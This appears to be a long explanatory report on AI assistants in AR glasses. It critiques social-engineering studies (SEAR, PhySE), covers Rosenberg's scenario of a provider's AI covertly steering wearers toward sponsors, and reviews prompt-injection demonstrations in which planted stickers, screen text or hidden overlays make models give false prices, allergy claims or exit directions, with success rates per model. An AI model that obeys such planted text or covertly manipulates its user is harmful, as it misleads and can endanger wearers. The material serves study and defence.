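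The question about feeling relaxed scored 4.67, the highest of 11 questions about the SEAR conversation. Bi and colleagues take this to show that AR reduces people's awareness of their situation and makes risky behaviour seem normal, but the question mentions neither awareness nor risk. The targets also weren't wearing the glasses, so it is unclear what "with AR" meant to them.

### The order and number of conversations

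The researchers say they rotated the roles of attacker and target, but they don't say whether they varied the order of the settings. If everyone started with the unaided conversation and finished with SEAR, the volunteers would have been more at ease by the end and might have known their partners better. The awkwardness of a first conversation could then explain some of the unaided setting's low score. Randomizing the order would prevent this, and the researchers may have done so without mentioning it.

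The number of conversations also doesn't seem to match the number of settings. The dataset paper describes 60 people and three settings, which makes 180 conversations if each person was the target once in each setting. The conference paper adds a fourth setting, the glasses without a model, which should bring the total to 240, but the total is still 180. Bi and colleagues don't explain where the ratings for the extra setting came from. This has little effect on the main result, because the comparison between SEAR and the unaided conversation doesn't depend on the added setting, but it makes the score of 3.33 for the glasses alone harder to interpret.

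### Did PhySE do better?

Yu and colleagues evaluated PhySE with 60 participants and 360 conversations. Its experience score was 4.83, against 4.73 for SEAR.

PhySE's average rating was only 0.10 points higher than SEAR's. Of the 60 people who rated PhySE, 50 gave it the top mark of 5 and ten gave it a 4, for a total of 290 points compared with SEAR's 284. If the scores came from two separate groups, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) would be about 0.08, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. If the same people rated both systems, comparing each person's two ratings might give a clearer answer, but Yu and colleagues report no such test. SEAR's score was also so close to the maximum that PhySE had little room to score higher.

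Yu and colleagues also report that people were more willing to respond to PhySE's users through all four kinds of contact, with the largest gains for text messages and phone calls. Again, they give no figures for an unaided conversation. They asked about trust before and after in their questionnaire but present no results for either question, even though PhySE is built around an equation for trust.

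In an ablation test, researchers remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. PhySE's experience score fell to 2.93 without the trained image model and to 3.00 without the agent that chooses strategies. Surprisingly, both scores are slightly below the 3.03 for a conversation with no technology.

Yu and colleagues conclude that both parts contribute to the quality of the conversation. That doesn't explain why having only one part would be no better than having no help. The score of 4.13 for the glasses with an ordinary model, which had neither part, is even harder to explain.

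The reduced versions may have worked badly. Without the image model, the agent may have had no profile of the target, so the attacker would have waited almost six seconds for a generic remark. Without the agent, the attacker may have had a profile but no suggested lines, and would have had to read facts about the target while trying to talk. The paper doesn't specify what, if anything, replaced the missing part. But this explanation is only partly convincing, because SEAR without its agent also left the attacker with a model and no suggested strategy, and that setting scored 4.13.

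The volunteers may also have noticed which versions were incomplete and marked them down, or rated them in a different session. A more informative test would replace the image model with SEAR's lookup, and the agent with SEAR's fixed stages, while keeping everything else the same. This would compare each new part with the one it was designed to improve on.

### Are these three studies or one?

A third study, *UNSEEN*, tests a defence against SEAR. Tianlong Yu, Yang Yang, Kailong Wang and Ting Bi co-wrote *UNSEEN*, SEAR and PhySE. Each study had 60 participants, 28 men and 32 women, aged 23 to 62 with an average age of 34.

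The results for SEAR are identical too. PhySE's comparison repeats the original averages and spread of scores for the unaided conversation, the glasses with a model and SEAR. *UNSEEN* repeats the original percentages for every answer to the four willingness questions. New groups of volunteers would not reproduce all these numbers exactly. The researchers must have reused the SEAR ratings, and they probably invited the same people back for the new settings.

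The conversation counts fit this explanation. The PhySE paper mentions seven settings but lists six, three of which are also in the SEAR dataset. At 60 conversations per setting, SEAR's 180 conversations plus 180 new ones would make PhySE's 360. *UNSEEN* also has six settings, including two from SEAR, so its 360 conversations could be 120 old ones and 240 new ones. If so, the three studies together contain about 600 different conversations rather than 900.

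This is a reconstruction that the papers don't confirm. Yu and colleagues call PhySE's 360 conversations a "novel dataset", and neither later paper explains whether its participants were new. The dataset paper covers only the original 180 conversations, so it can't resolve the question.

Researchers can reuse data if they disclose it, but the later studies then add less evidence. SEAR's score of 4.73 appears in three papers but comes from a single set of answers from 60 people. Reusing the data also weakens the comparison with PhySE. Bi and colleagues first posted their paper on April 16, 2025, a year before the PhySE paper, so the SEAR ratings were probably already old when people rated PhySE. Anyone who came back for the later study would also have had a better idea of what the researchers hoped to find.

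No outside team appears to have repeated the experiments or published a detailed critique. The researchers have put the data for all three studies online. If the files group each person's answers, others may be able to check whether the same people appear in each study and whether their trust rose with their enjoyment of the conversation.

### Did the conversations sound natural?

The studies provide better evidence on the more modest question of whether people can use an AI's help in a conversation without spoiling it for the other person. Targets gave SEAR 4.52 out of 5 for how natural the opening was, 4.52 for the pace, and 4.48 for how sincere the attacker's interest in the conversation seemed. Yu and colleagues report that 61.7% found the opening "very natural".

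Here the volunteers' knowledge of the experiment makes the result somewhat more impressive. They knew their partner might be repeating a machine's suggestions, so they were well placed to notice stilted phrasing or odd pauses, yet few of them gave low ratings. This suggests that SEAR's suggestions were good enough for short, friendly conversations with cooperative partners. Asking volunteers the same questions about unaided conversations would have shown whether SEAR made the attackers sound more natural, less natural or no different.

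Bi and colleagues report that 7.7% of comments on SEAR described the dialogue as artificial, which they attribute to suggestions that did not suit the local way of speaking. That percentage represents a single comment, because in the first version of their paper they counted 13 written comments, 11 of them positive. At least 47 of the 60 volunteers wrote nothing, and some of them may have noticed the same problem. Yu and colleagues also mention occasional artificial phrasing in PhySE.

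## How could the company behind the glasses influence the wearer?

In SEAR, the wearer uses an AI against someone else, but the provider that runs the assistant could use the same abilities against the wearer. The provider decides what the assistant recommends and can often observe what the wearer does next. Rosenberg gives the fullest account of this threat in his January 2026 chapter on augmented reality. The chapter is a forecast, and he reports no experiment in which glasses or a headset changed what anyone bought or believed.

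### The control loop

Rosenberg takes his model from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system towards a goal. His example is home heating. The owner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a thermostat switches the heater on or off to keep the house close to the setting. He then puts a person in the place of the house:

| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Influencing a wearer |
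|---|---|---|
| Goal | The temperature the owner sets | A sponsor's aim, such as getting the wearer to enter a shop and buy a product |
| System | The house | The wearer |
| Sensor | The thermometer | Cameras, microphones and location receivers, perhaps with eye trackers or heart-rate monitors, and a multimodal model that interprets the readings |
| Controller | The thermostat | A generative AI system that chooses the next tactic |
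| Means of control | The heater | The sights and sounds the device adds, including speech |

In Rosenberg's AI Manipulation Problem, the AI tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats the process. Online advertisers already do something similar more slowly when they show several versions of an ad, count the clicks and drop the versions that fail. In Rosenberg's loop, the AI adjusts within a single conversation, while the wearer is still deciding.

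Rosenberg accepts that a good salesperson also watches a customer's face and changes the pitch, but argues that an AI would know more about the customer and have more tactics to choose from.

A thermostat works because the heater reliably warms the house and the thermometer reliably measures the result. For an influence loop to work the same way, he would need to show that its tactics change the wearer's mind and that its sensors reveal whether they did. If the sensors misread the wearer, repeating the loop won't help, just as a thermostat with a broken thermometer runs the heater at the wrong times.

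### The couple in the coffeehouse

Rosenberg's main example is a man in AR glasses who sits in a coffeehouse and wants to buy a car. A sponsor has paid the company behind the glasses for the right to target him. This step needs no new technology, since online ad companies already sell access to likely car buyers.

The system waits until he looks away and then adds a couple at the next table, so realistic that he takes them for customers. This is well beyond what the glasses people buy can do, because the system would need to track where he is looking, map the room and draw two lifelike people in real chairs. Only a headset comes close, and Rosenberg does not test whether the couple would fool anyone.

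Lightweight glasses that could do all this are still in development. Meta's prototype, Orion, comes with a separate wireless computing unit and a wristband, according to TechInsights' *Meta Innovates in Data Processing for AR Glasses* (2026). The chips in the glasses have to run on about a tenth of the power a smartphone's chips use. The journalist Nilay Patel, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that makers currently have to either send continuous video to the cloud or build something the size of a Vision Pro with a separate battery.

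The couple start chatting within earshot. A language model could write this conversation today, and synthetic voices could speak it through the glasses. But without a display, the man would hear two voices coming from an empty table. He might not notice in a crowded room, but he could easily check.

Next, the system looks for signs that he is listening, such as a glance, a slight smile or a change in his pupils. The cameras on everyday glasses point outwards, so they can't see him smile. His head movements would roughly show what he is facing, and the microphone could pick up a laugh. Rosenberg suggests that the wearer's pupils might contract when the couple say something provocative, but pupils usually widen when a person is aroused or thinking hard, and they also respond to light. A system that relied on them could easily get his reaction wrong.

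Once he is listening, the couple say how happy they are with their new car. If he seems interested in the engine, they say more about its performance. If his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject. A language model could easily adapt the conversation in this way if it received a reliable signal of his interest.

The man believes he has overheard two satisfied owners with nothing to sell, so he is less cautious than he would be with the same words in an advertisement. This deception doesn't depend on the loop, because a fixed recording of the couple, played to everyone in the room, would hide the sponsor just as well. The example therefore combines two threats that could exist separately. One is disguised advertising, which needs convincing graphics, and the other is advertising that adapts to its target, which needs good sensors.

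### Products, people and places that adapt

Rosenberg expects disguised advertising to take several forms. One is *virtual product placement*, in which a sponsor pays to insert an object or event into the wearer's surroundings. For example, a sports fan might see a passer-by in his team's jersey, which advertises a bar a few blocks ahead. The friend walking beside him might see a different promotion or nothing unusual. The practice would be hard to investigate because a journalist who walked down the same street would not see what the fan saw.

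A *virtual spokesperson* is a simulated character who talks to the wearer on a sponsor's behalf. Rosenberg predicts that shops, restaurants and gyms will use virtual spokespeople because they cost less than staff. He cites *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film in which a family wearing AI glasses orders a meal. The husband, wife and son each see a different server, who reads their expressions and talks them into spending more. Rosenberg doesn't consider this kind of selling a threat to society. He worries more that governments or other groups could use the same methods to spread propaganda.

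Some parts of what Rosenberg predicts already exist in headsets. Meta's Canadian privacy policy for devices, in force since June 2026, covers spoken conversations with AI-powered characters on Quest headsets and allows Meta to show advertisements and sponsored content there (Meta, 2026). The policy doesn't describe characters that promote products, so the combination remains a prediction.

He also describes avatars that change to suit the target, which he calls *intellimorphic*. An avatar could adjust its apparent gender, clothes, accent and mannerisms based on what had worked on the wearer before. It could also blend a little of the wearer's face into its own. Rosenberg cites research in which such blending made people trust a computer-generated face more, and suggests that the resemblance reminds them of family. The glasses' outward-facing cameras would rarely capture the wearer's face,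 but a provider that also runs a social network may already have photographs of it.

The glasses could also change how the wearer's surroundings look. In a shop, they might slightly brighten the aisle with the expensive products or cast a virtual spotlight on one of them. They could also hide things. In Rosenberg's most extreme example, wearers see construction fences in place of homeless encampments.

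Hiding an object is harder than highlighting it. Most see-through lenses can only add light to a scene, so a virtual fence drawn to hide something would look faint and transparent in daylight. A headset that shows its wearer a live video of their surroundings can replace any part of the picture, but these headsets are bulky and few people wear them in the street.

### Which advantages come from the glasses?

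Rosenberg lists seven ways an AI agent could have an advantage in a conversation. He compares the agent with a human salesperson, not with a chatbot on a phone, so his list doesn't separate the dangers of AR from those of AI in general.

Four of the seven depend on the model and would apply equally on a laptop:

- **Information:** The agent can cite more facts than the user can check during the conversation.
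- **Strategy:** Developers can train it in sales, negotiation and psychology.
- **Intelligence:** It may reason and plan better than the user.
- **Authority:** The user may defer to it because it seems so capable.

Glasses extend two more advantages, which a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations also has. Rosenberg calls one *familiarity*: the agent knows the user's interests and history, while the user knows nothing reliable about the agent. With glasses, the agent could also know where the wearer goes, whom they meet and which shelf they are looking at. The other is *continuity*, which means that the company learns which tactics work on a particular person. In AR, the same system can appear as a shop assistant, a waiter and a gym trainer, each in the place where the wearer would expect to meet them, and the wearer may not realize that the characters are related.

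The last is *emotional*. The agent can read feelings in the user's face and voice, but its own expressions don't reflect any feelings the user could read in return. A text chatbot lacks this advantage, but an AI on a video call has it too, and a phone's front camera has a much better view of the user's face than the camera on a pair of glasses.

Glasses mainly give the company better timing. An assistant on a laptop might recommend a brand of coffee in the morning, while one in glasses could do it as the wearer reaches for a rival brand.

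### Can a machine read the wearer's reactions?

Scientists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they don't do so consistently enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the expression. People also scowl when they concentrate, and expressions vary with culture and situation.

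Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They found more regularity than Barrett did, as particular expressions tended to accompany similar situations across the world. The two sets of results are compatible, because a pattern that holds across millions of videos can still be a poor guide to whether one person likes what he is hearing.

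However, an influence loop may not need to identify emotions. It could track whether the wearer stops, asks about the price or buys. These actions come later than a smile, but they are closer to what a sponsor pays for. A shopkeeper can similarly compare two window displays by counting the customers who come in, without knowing how anyone felt. The dispute over emotion therefore weakens the coffeehouse example, with its moment-by-moment adjustments, more than the general idea of a system that learns what influences someone.

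Current products also limit eye and face tracking. The UK version of Meta's device policy, effective from October 12, 2026, describes eye and facial-expression tracking only for the Quest Pro headset, and only if the wearer turns it on (Meta, 2026). The headset processes the raw images itself, but apps can receive simplified data about gaze and expressions.

The always-on glasses that Meta wants to build would sense much more. Fortune (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta was testing prototypes that record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. According to UploadVR, Meta planned to delete these recordings after processing them, and at that stage did not intend to turn on the recording light. Deletion would reduce the harm from a leak or a curious employee, but it wouldn't prevent a control loop, which can respond to each measurement without storing it, as a simple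 thermostat does.

### A voice doesn't need graphics

Rosenberg's chapter offers an answer to the shortage of suitable hardware, because he expects assistants to influence people mainly through conversation, as a voice in the ear that informs, reminds and guides them all day. Audio glasses can deliver that voice without a camera, and Meta added camera-free smart glasses to its range in September 2026, according to Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026*.

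Biased advice is also harder to notice when it is spoken. A search page shows several results and often labels the paid ones, but an assistant that answers aloud may name only one café, so the wearer doesn't hear the alternatives.

This reply makes the threat more plausible but less specific to augmented reality. The wearer knows that the assistant is speaking and doesn't mistake a virtual person for a real one, so Rosenberg's account of how the mind accepts virtual objects as real no longer matters. The assistant is then an adviser with a hidden interest, and it could speak through ordinary earbuds, although a camera would still help it choose when to speak.

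### Would a company risk its reputation?

A company caught placing fake customers in coffeehouses could lose many of its own customers. Makers of AI glasses face public hostility, though so far mostly over recording. *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) describes how online criticism has affected wearers. Schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues have begun to ban the glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026).

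Companies can also make money without advertising. Meta began requiring a subscription for one feature of its glasses in July 2026, according to *Meta locks essential Ray-Bans feature behind a paywall* (Henderson, 2026).

But manipulation only damages a company's reputation if people find out. A simulated couple would cause a scandal as soon as one customer tried to talk to them. A recommendation that slightly favours a sponsor is much harder to spot, because wearers can't see what the assistant would have recommended otherwise. Fear of exposure should therefore deter companies from Rosenberg's spectacular examples more than from his mundane ones.

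### What Meta does with conversations and pictures

Meta already uses people's voice and text conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the posts and ads they see elsewhere on its platforms. It announced that this would start on December 16, 2025 (Meta, 2025). Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might later see an ad for hiking boots. Meta said it doesn't use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation or several other sensitive subjects to show ads.

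The change includes conversations held through glasses. Roytburg (2025) mentions the Ray-Ban Display, and UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December* mentions Meta's smart glasses and Quest headsets in general. Meta's own software uses the conversations to decide which ads to show, and advertisers don't receive them. iAfrica reported that the initial launch excluded the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea. UploadVR noted that Google did not use conversations with Gemini for targeted advertising at the time.

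Pictures are more complicated. Photos and videos that wearers take for themselves stay on the glasses until they move them to their phone, according to Meta (2026), and only the wearer can see them unless they share them. When a wearer asks the assistant about something in view, however, the glasses take a picture that Meta stores and contractors may review, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*

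Meta told Engadget that it doesn't use the content of people's photos and videos for advertising or to train its AI. That can't be true of every picture, because Engadget also reports that contractors help train the AI by labelling pictures shown to the assistant. The promise probably covers only the wearer's own photos and videos, so it's unclear whether Meta uses other pictures for advertising. Meta's UK policy lists advertising among the general purposes for which it uses information from its wearable products.

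Even if Meta never used a wearer's pictures for advertising, the conversation about them could reveal much the same information. If a wearer looks at a pair of boots and asks whether they are good for hiking, the assistant's reply may name the brand and model. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers the AI's responses as well as the user's prompts. Meta could therefore use the text of a reply to target ads based on what the camera captured, although no source confirms that it does.

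Wearers can control some of this. *How to stop Meta training its AI models on your smart glasses* (Bell, 2026) describes a setting for AI training that also affects whether workers can review photos and videos. The setting does not cover the use of conversations for ads.

These practices form part of Rosenberg's loop. Meta learns about a person through the glasses, influences them through ads on Instagram and can measure whether they respond. But the ads appear later, in a feed where people expect advertising. This is targeted advertising with an additional source of data, without the disguise and immediate adjustment that make the coffeehouse example alarming.

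### Does the assistant recommend what pays?

Meta's newer agent, Muse, comes closer to influencing a decision as the person makes it, because it can shop for them. In September 2026, Meta announced that it would bring Muse to its glasses (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*).

Muse's business model isn't based on advertising. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that Muse has paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month, but that Meta expects most people to use the free version. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company expected to profit over time by taking a small fee from transactions. Fried adds that Muse won't provide the same data for targeted advertising as Meta's other services.

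Analyst Abdullah Al Rezwan, who writes the newsletter MBI Deep Dives, thinks Muse may never need to carry ads, because its visits to online shops can inform the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Rijo (2026) describes his argument in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*. Rezwan is interpreting Meta's incentives, and Meta has not announced such a practice.

A transaction fee also gives Meta a reason to favor shops that pay it. Suppose one shop sells a kettle for $40 and pays Meta a fee, while another sells the same kettle for $36 and pays nothing. An agent working for the shopper would mention the $36 kettle, but Meta earns money only if the shopper buys the $40 one. The agent could steer the shopper toward it without showing anything that looks like an ad. Meta has not published the size of its fee, so the strength of this incentive is unknown.

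Some evidence shows how Muse narrows a shopper's choices. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agent's instruction file, which the outlet State of Brand had reported. Muse checks at most three web stores per request and must fill its top five recommendations with well-known merchants. Shoppers can pay within the chat only for items in Meta's own catalogue.

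These rules favour some sellers, but they aren't evidence that anyone paid for a recommendation. Sticking to established merchants could simply protect shoppers from fraud, and limiting the search saves time and computing costs. Either way, shoppers choose from a short list without knowing how Meta drew it up.

### Would more privacy solve the problem?

*Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Private Processing, a system Meta is preparing for its glasses that should prevent the company from reading the data the system handles. The glasses send a request with anonymous credentials through another company's relay, so that Meta can't link it to an account. Before sending any personal information, they check the server's hardware and software against a public record, and don't connect if the check fails. The server then processes the data in a protected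 area that Meta can't access. Any data it keeps stays encrypted with a key that the user provides.

If the system works as described, Meta shouldn't be able to read those conversations and add them to an advertising profile. But the assistant could still serve interests other than the wearer's. Software inside the protected area needs to know what the wearer sees and says to help them. If its instructions were to favour a sponsor, it could use that information to do so without revealing any of it to Meta.

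The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, points out in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that today's AI agents have no duty to act in their users' best interest. People may assume otherwise from the word "agent", because human agents often have that duty.

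## How could an outsider make the glasses mislead the wearer?

An assistant can work only for its wearer and still give a false answer. When the wearer looks at a packet of cookies and asks how many calories it contains, the model receives the question and a picture. The picture includes any text in front of the camera and, on some systems, anything other software has drawn on the display. The model often can't distinguish text that belongs to the scene from text someone added to change its answer, and the sticker beside the parking sign exploits this weakness.

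### Two ways in

In *Evil Vizier*, Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider attacks through software or the physical scene. In the software route, a developer unknowingly adds a hostile package to an application, for example from GitHub or the asset store of Unity, a widely used game engine.

The package has no special privileges in this scenario, but engines such as Unity let components share much of the scene. Web browsers, by contrast, often isolate outside code. The package can therefore detect when the application queries the model, add objects to the view, or change text that the developer left accessible. It can't reach the parts of the application that the developer made private or cancel a question once the wearer has asked it.

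The physical route needs no code. The outsider puts a sticker on a product or a message on a screen and waits for a wearer to ask the glasses about it. This route matters more for the glasses that most people buy, because they run the maker's closed software. Zhang and colleagues considered digital tampering with such devices very difficult, but one researcher has since managed it, according to Arntz (2026) in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*.

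### Four demonstrations

Zhang and colleagues tried out these routes on four systems:

| System | Point of entry | What the user saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest 3 headset with QuestCameraKit and GPT-4o | A hostile package that submits its own question when the wearer asks one | A different answer played over the real one, such as an unrelated story or directions away from a door |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses with Meta's assistant | A sticker on a product, or text on a screen | False nutrition information, or an advertisement in place of a description |
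| XR-Objects, Google's prototype for Android | A hostile package that adds text to the view | False names, prices, calorie counts and allergy statements attached to real products |
| LLMR, Microsoft's tool for creating virtual objects on request, on a HoloLens 2 headset | A hostile package that changes the user's request | The wrong shape, an object that blocked the view, or an invisible one that blocked the controls |

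Some of these results would annoy a wearer without deceiving them. A wearer who asks what is in front of them and hears a story about a quaint little village knows that something has gone wrong. The LLMR attacks are mostly sabotage or spying, such as prompts that could delete virtual objects or reveal the user's location.

The more deceptive answers were plausible. In an unaltered scene, the Ray-Ban assistant reported about 170 calories for one brand of cookies, but with a sticker added to the scene, it named another brand and reported about 200. When asked to describe a screen with planted text, both the Ray-Ban glasses and the Quest announced a 10% sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain.

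These attacks are proofs of concept on models from 2025 or earlier. The paper gives examples of attacks that worked and a few that didn't, but no success rate. It classifies many of the outcomes as "confusion" but doesn't test whether the answers confused or fooled anyone, and it acknowledges leaving human factors underexplored.

### A false label on a drink

XR-Objects is the clearest case of a false answer attached to a real object. Its software recognises an object in the camera's view, such as a bottle, and crops the picture to it. It sends the crop to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in this test, with a preset request for details such as the product's name, cost and calories. The reply appears in a menu that stays fixed to the bottle as the user moves.

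XR-Objects is vulnerable because it sends the model a copy of what is on the screen, including virtual content, instead of the camera's original image. In the demonstration, a malicious software package drew faint text over the scene, and the model treated it as an instruction. The menu for one drink then showed a price of $9,999. Other planted text made the model report 50 calories regardless of the true figure, state that a product contained no allergens, or describe expired food as fresh.

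The $9,999 soft drink shows that the outsider controls the label, but nobody would believe that price. Zhang and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, in which a competitor changes the price or calorie count of one of two drinks to make shoppers choose the other. A false allergy statement would be more dangerous. The bottle would still list the ingredients, but a shopper who trusts the floating menu has less reason to check them.

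The hostile package could draw a false label itself. Using the model instead helps the outsider because the false claim appears in the application's own menu, in the same format as the true ones, and the package doesn't have to recognise the product.

Even without an attack, the model infers some details, such as the shop's price for a bottle, that a photograph doesn't normally show. A shopper who is used to slightly wrong prices may not see another one as a sign of tampering.

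### Is a label on the object harder to doubt?

A false claim on a web page comes with clues that help readers judge it, such as the name of the site and other results to compare it with. A label that the glasses display on a bottle doesn't show who wrote it, and it appears where people expect the manufacturer's information. It may therefore be harder to doubt, but this is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to show people the same false claim on the object and on a web page, and compare how many believed it in each case.

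The closest support comes from interviews in *From Following to Understanding* (2025). All 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of content from models such as ChatGPT, but they didn't express similar scepticism about the AR instructions they had followed. The researchers suggest that the overlays felt like part of the task and that the lack of visible sources may have discouraged questions. However, the participants were comparing chatbots in general with one set of instructions, so the difference may have had little to do with where the text appeared.

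Another experiment, however, shows that putting information into someone's view doesn't automatically make them trust it. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) compared three AR designs with a button for pedestrians dealing with self-driving vehicles. People trusted the button most, with a median rating of 6.00, and the AR overlay least, at 4.79. But crossing in front of a vehicle is a much riskier decision than choosing a drink, and the comparison didn't involve false labels.

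### Changing what a real sign says

An overlay can also mislead the wearer with no language model involved. In *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) show a motorway sign for Exit 3 where a virtual mirror-image 3 makes the number look like an 8. In another scene, the real sign points right to the emergency room, but a virtual arrow directs the wearer left.

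The first example changes the number on the sign, so the driver never sees the true one. The second leaves the sign intact and adds a false instruction, which an attentive visitor could catch. Xiu and Gorlatova also describe overlays that hide information without replacing it. An attack can alter single characters, whole phrases, or patterns such as arrows and colours. To represent these attacks, the researchers recorded 452 pairs of videos in 202 scenes, each pair showing the real view and the altered one.

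Adding a few strokes is easier than hiding an object. On a sign with pale lettering, even a see-through lens could turn a 3 into an 8, though the device would need a headset's tracking to keep the strokes aligned with the sign as the wearer moved.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assume that an outsider places such overlays through an application on the headset, with the same permissions as any other and no control over the operating system. It can't change another application's overlays, but it can add its own next to them. In one of their scenes, a virtual label says that a box comes from France, while a virtual arrow says that it comes from the Netherlands. In another, a text box tells the driver to park beside a virtual "No Parking" sign.

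The researchers recorded 312 such scenes on a Quest 3, half of them with contradictions. Ten people watched the videos and largely agreed with the researchers about which contained a contradiction. For convenience, a single application produced both the honest and the hostile overlays, so the recordings don't show whether a real headset would let one application interfere with another in this way.

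A contradiction also warns the wearer, because someone who sees two countries of origin knows that one is wrong. The driver who sees Exit 8 has no such warning. Xiu and colleagues say they have not yet verified how these overlays affect people's behaviour.

### Planted text in real places

Two 2026 studies measured how often text in a physical scene misleads newer or more varied models. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) placed objects such as whiteboards in an office, in a home and on a suburban street. The text on them told the model to describe the place as something else. In one example, the model called the street a library.

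Li and Chen distinguish between a model that is misled and one that only reports the text. If an assistant says it sees a street with a sign labeling it a library, the wearer learns about the sign and can ignore it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model adopted the false description. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 55.8% of real-world images with GPT-4o-mini and 52.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It succeeded on about 60% of simulated scenes with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

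The real-world figures come from 216 images, but many are altered copies. The researchers applied five changes, such as blurring and cropping, to the photographs they took. If they did this to every photograph, they started with only 36.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses, in real rooms with printed text in view. They gave the photographs to 12 models and asked the kinds of questions a wearer might ask. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded with five of the models, in bright photographs taken from up to two metres away:

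| Model | Refused to describe the scene | Gave the wrong exit direction | Missed a hazard such as stairs | Described a person negatively |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

The results vary too much for a single success rate to be meaningful. Newer models aren't consistently safer. The text about hazards misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 88% of cases and never misled Gemini 3 Flash, but the newer model gave the wrong exit direction more than twice as often. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 photographs per task, so small differences mean little. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 60% for real settings, but its results include a rate of 100%.

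Distance reduced the effect. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B's rate fell from 67% at 1 metre to 29% at 2.5 metres, and GPT-4o's from 26% to zero. An outsider would therefore have to get the text fairly close to the wearer.

The photographs came from real glasses, but the researchers sent them to the models separately. The results don't show how the glasses' built-in assistant would have answered or what a wearer would have done. A sighted person who asks for the exit can read the official sign and may notice the odd sheet of paper beside it. The danger is greatest for a blind wearer who asks whether the path ahead is safe, because they may have no quick way to check the answer.

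### Text that the wearer can't see

Printed text is hard to hide by making it small. Kwon (2026), in *SEOYUN*, considers using the same weakness to prevent cheating, by printing text on exam papers that would make a student's glasses refuse to answer. Kwon has not yet tested this, but calculates that an eye at normal reading distance can resolve details of about 0.1 mm, while a typical wide-angle camera records one pixel for every 0.2 mm. Ordinary print too small for a person to read would therefore probably be too small for the glasses too, though zoom or a different camera could change this.

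An outsider could also hide content in the parts of a headset's camera picture that the wearer can't see. Xiu (2026), in *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes*, compared a Quest 3's screenshots with the view through its lenses. The screenshots are rectangular, but the area Xiu could see was roughly oval, so the software received corners of the picture that Xiu couldn't see.

Xiu placed virtual text in one of these corners in a road scene and asked GPT-5.4 which object was most related to safety. The model answered "the road intersection" and left out the stop sign, which it had identified in an ordinary photograph of the scene. Someone wearing the headset would have seen nothing suspicious. This is a single example, and the study measured only Xiu's field of view. Another wearer, or the same wearer with the headset fitted differently, might see some of the hidden text.

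### Mistakes that nobody planted

Some of the dangerous answers in these papers involve no attacker. Zhang and colleagues asked the Ray-Ban assistant how to clean the items in front of them, which were dirty dishes and a mobile phone. It gave washing instructions and didn't mention the phone. It also suggested a heating time for a bowl in a microwave without noticing that the bowl held a metal spoon and no food. The Quest system, which used GPT-4o, warned about metal in the microwave but also missed the phone. The researchers suspect that Meta's Ray-Ban assistant did worse because it relied on a weaker model.

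The paper presents these mistakes alongside its attacks because both could hurt the user. An outsider can steer the wearer with planted text, which pushes the answer in a chosen direction, but not with a random mistake. A more capable model might detect the phone and the spoon but still follow text on a sticker.

Xiu's study includes a similar case. In a kitchen, a stop sign lay in a part of the picture that the wearer couldn't see, and GPT-5.4 named it as the most safety-related object instead of the knife in plain view. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the paper describes the question as about safety in some descriptions and about hazards in others, and a stop sign is a reasonable answer only to the first.

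Researchers can blame planted text for a wrong answer only if they know how the model would have answered without it. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's answers about the cookies with and without the sticker. Li and colleagues blurred suspicious text in their photographs, and most of the wrong answers disappeared, so ordinary error can explain only a small share of them.

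## What do other experiments say about trust and persuasion through such devices?

An outsider can make a headset show a false price, but the shopper may ignore it, so researchers need experiments to learn whether people act on what a device shows or tells them. They have run a few, mostly with either a headset without a language model or a language model without a headset. Conclusions about what the two can do together are therefore largely inferred from studies of each one separately.

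### False colours, blocks and logos

In *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023), 21 people wore a Meta Quest 2 headset with an extra camera, which showed them the real room as live video. In one task, they had to click a mouse as soon as a red box on a real monitor turned green. When the headset once drew a green box over the red one, 15 of the 21 clicked. Nobody had clicked too early in 168 earlier trials with the headset but no virtual content.

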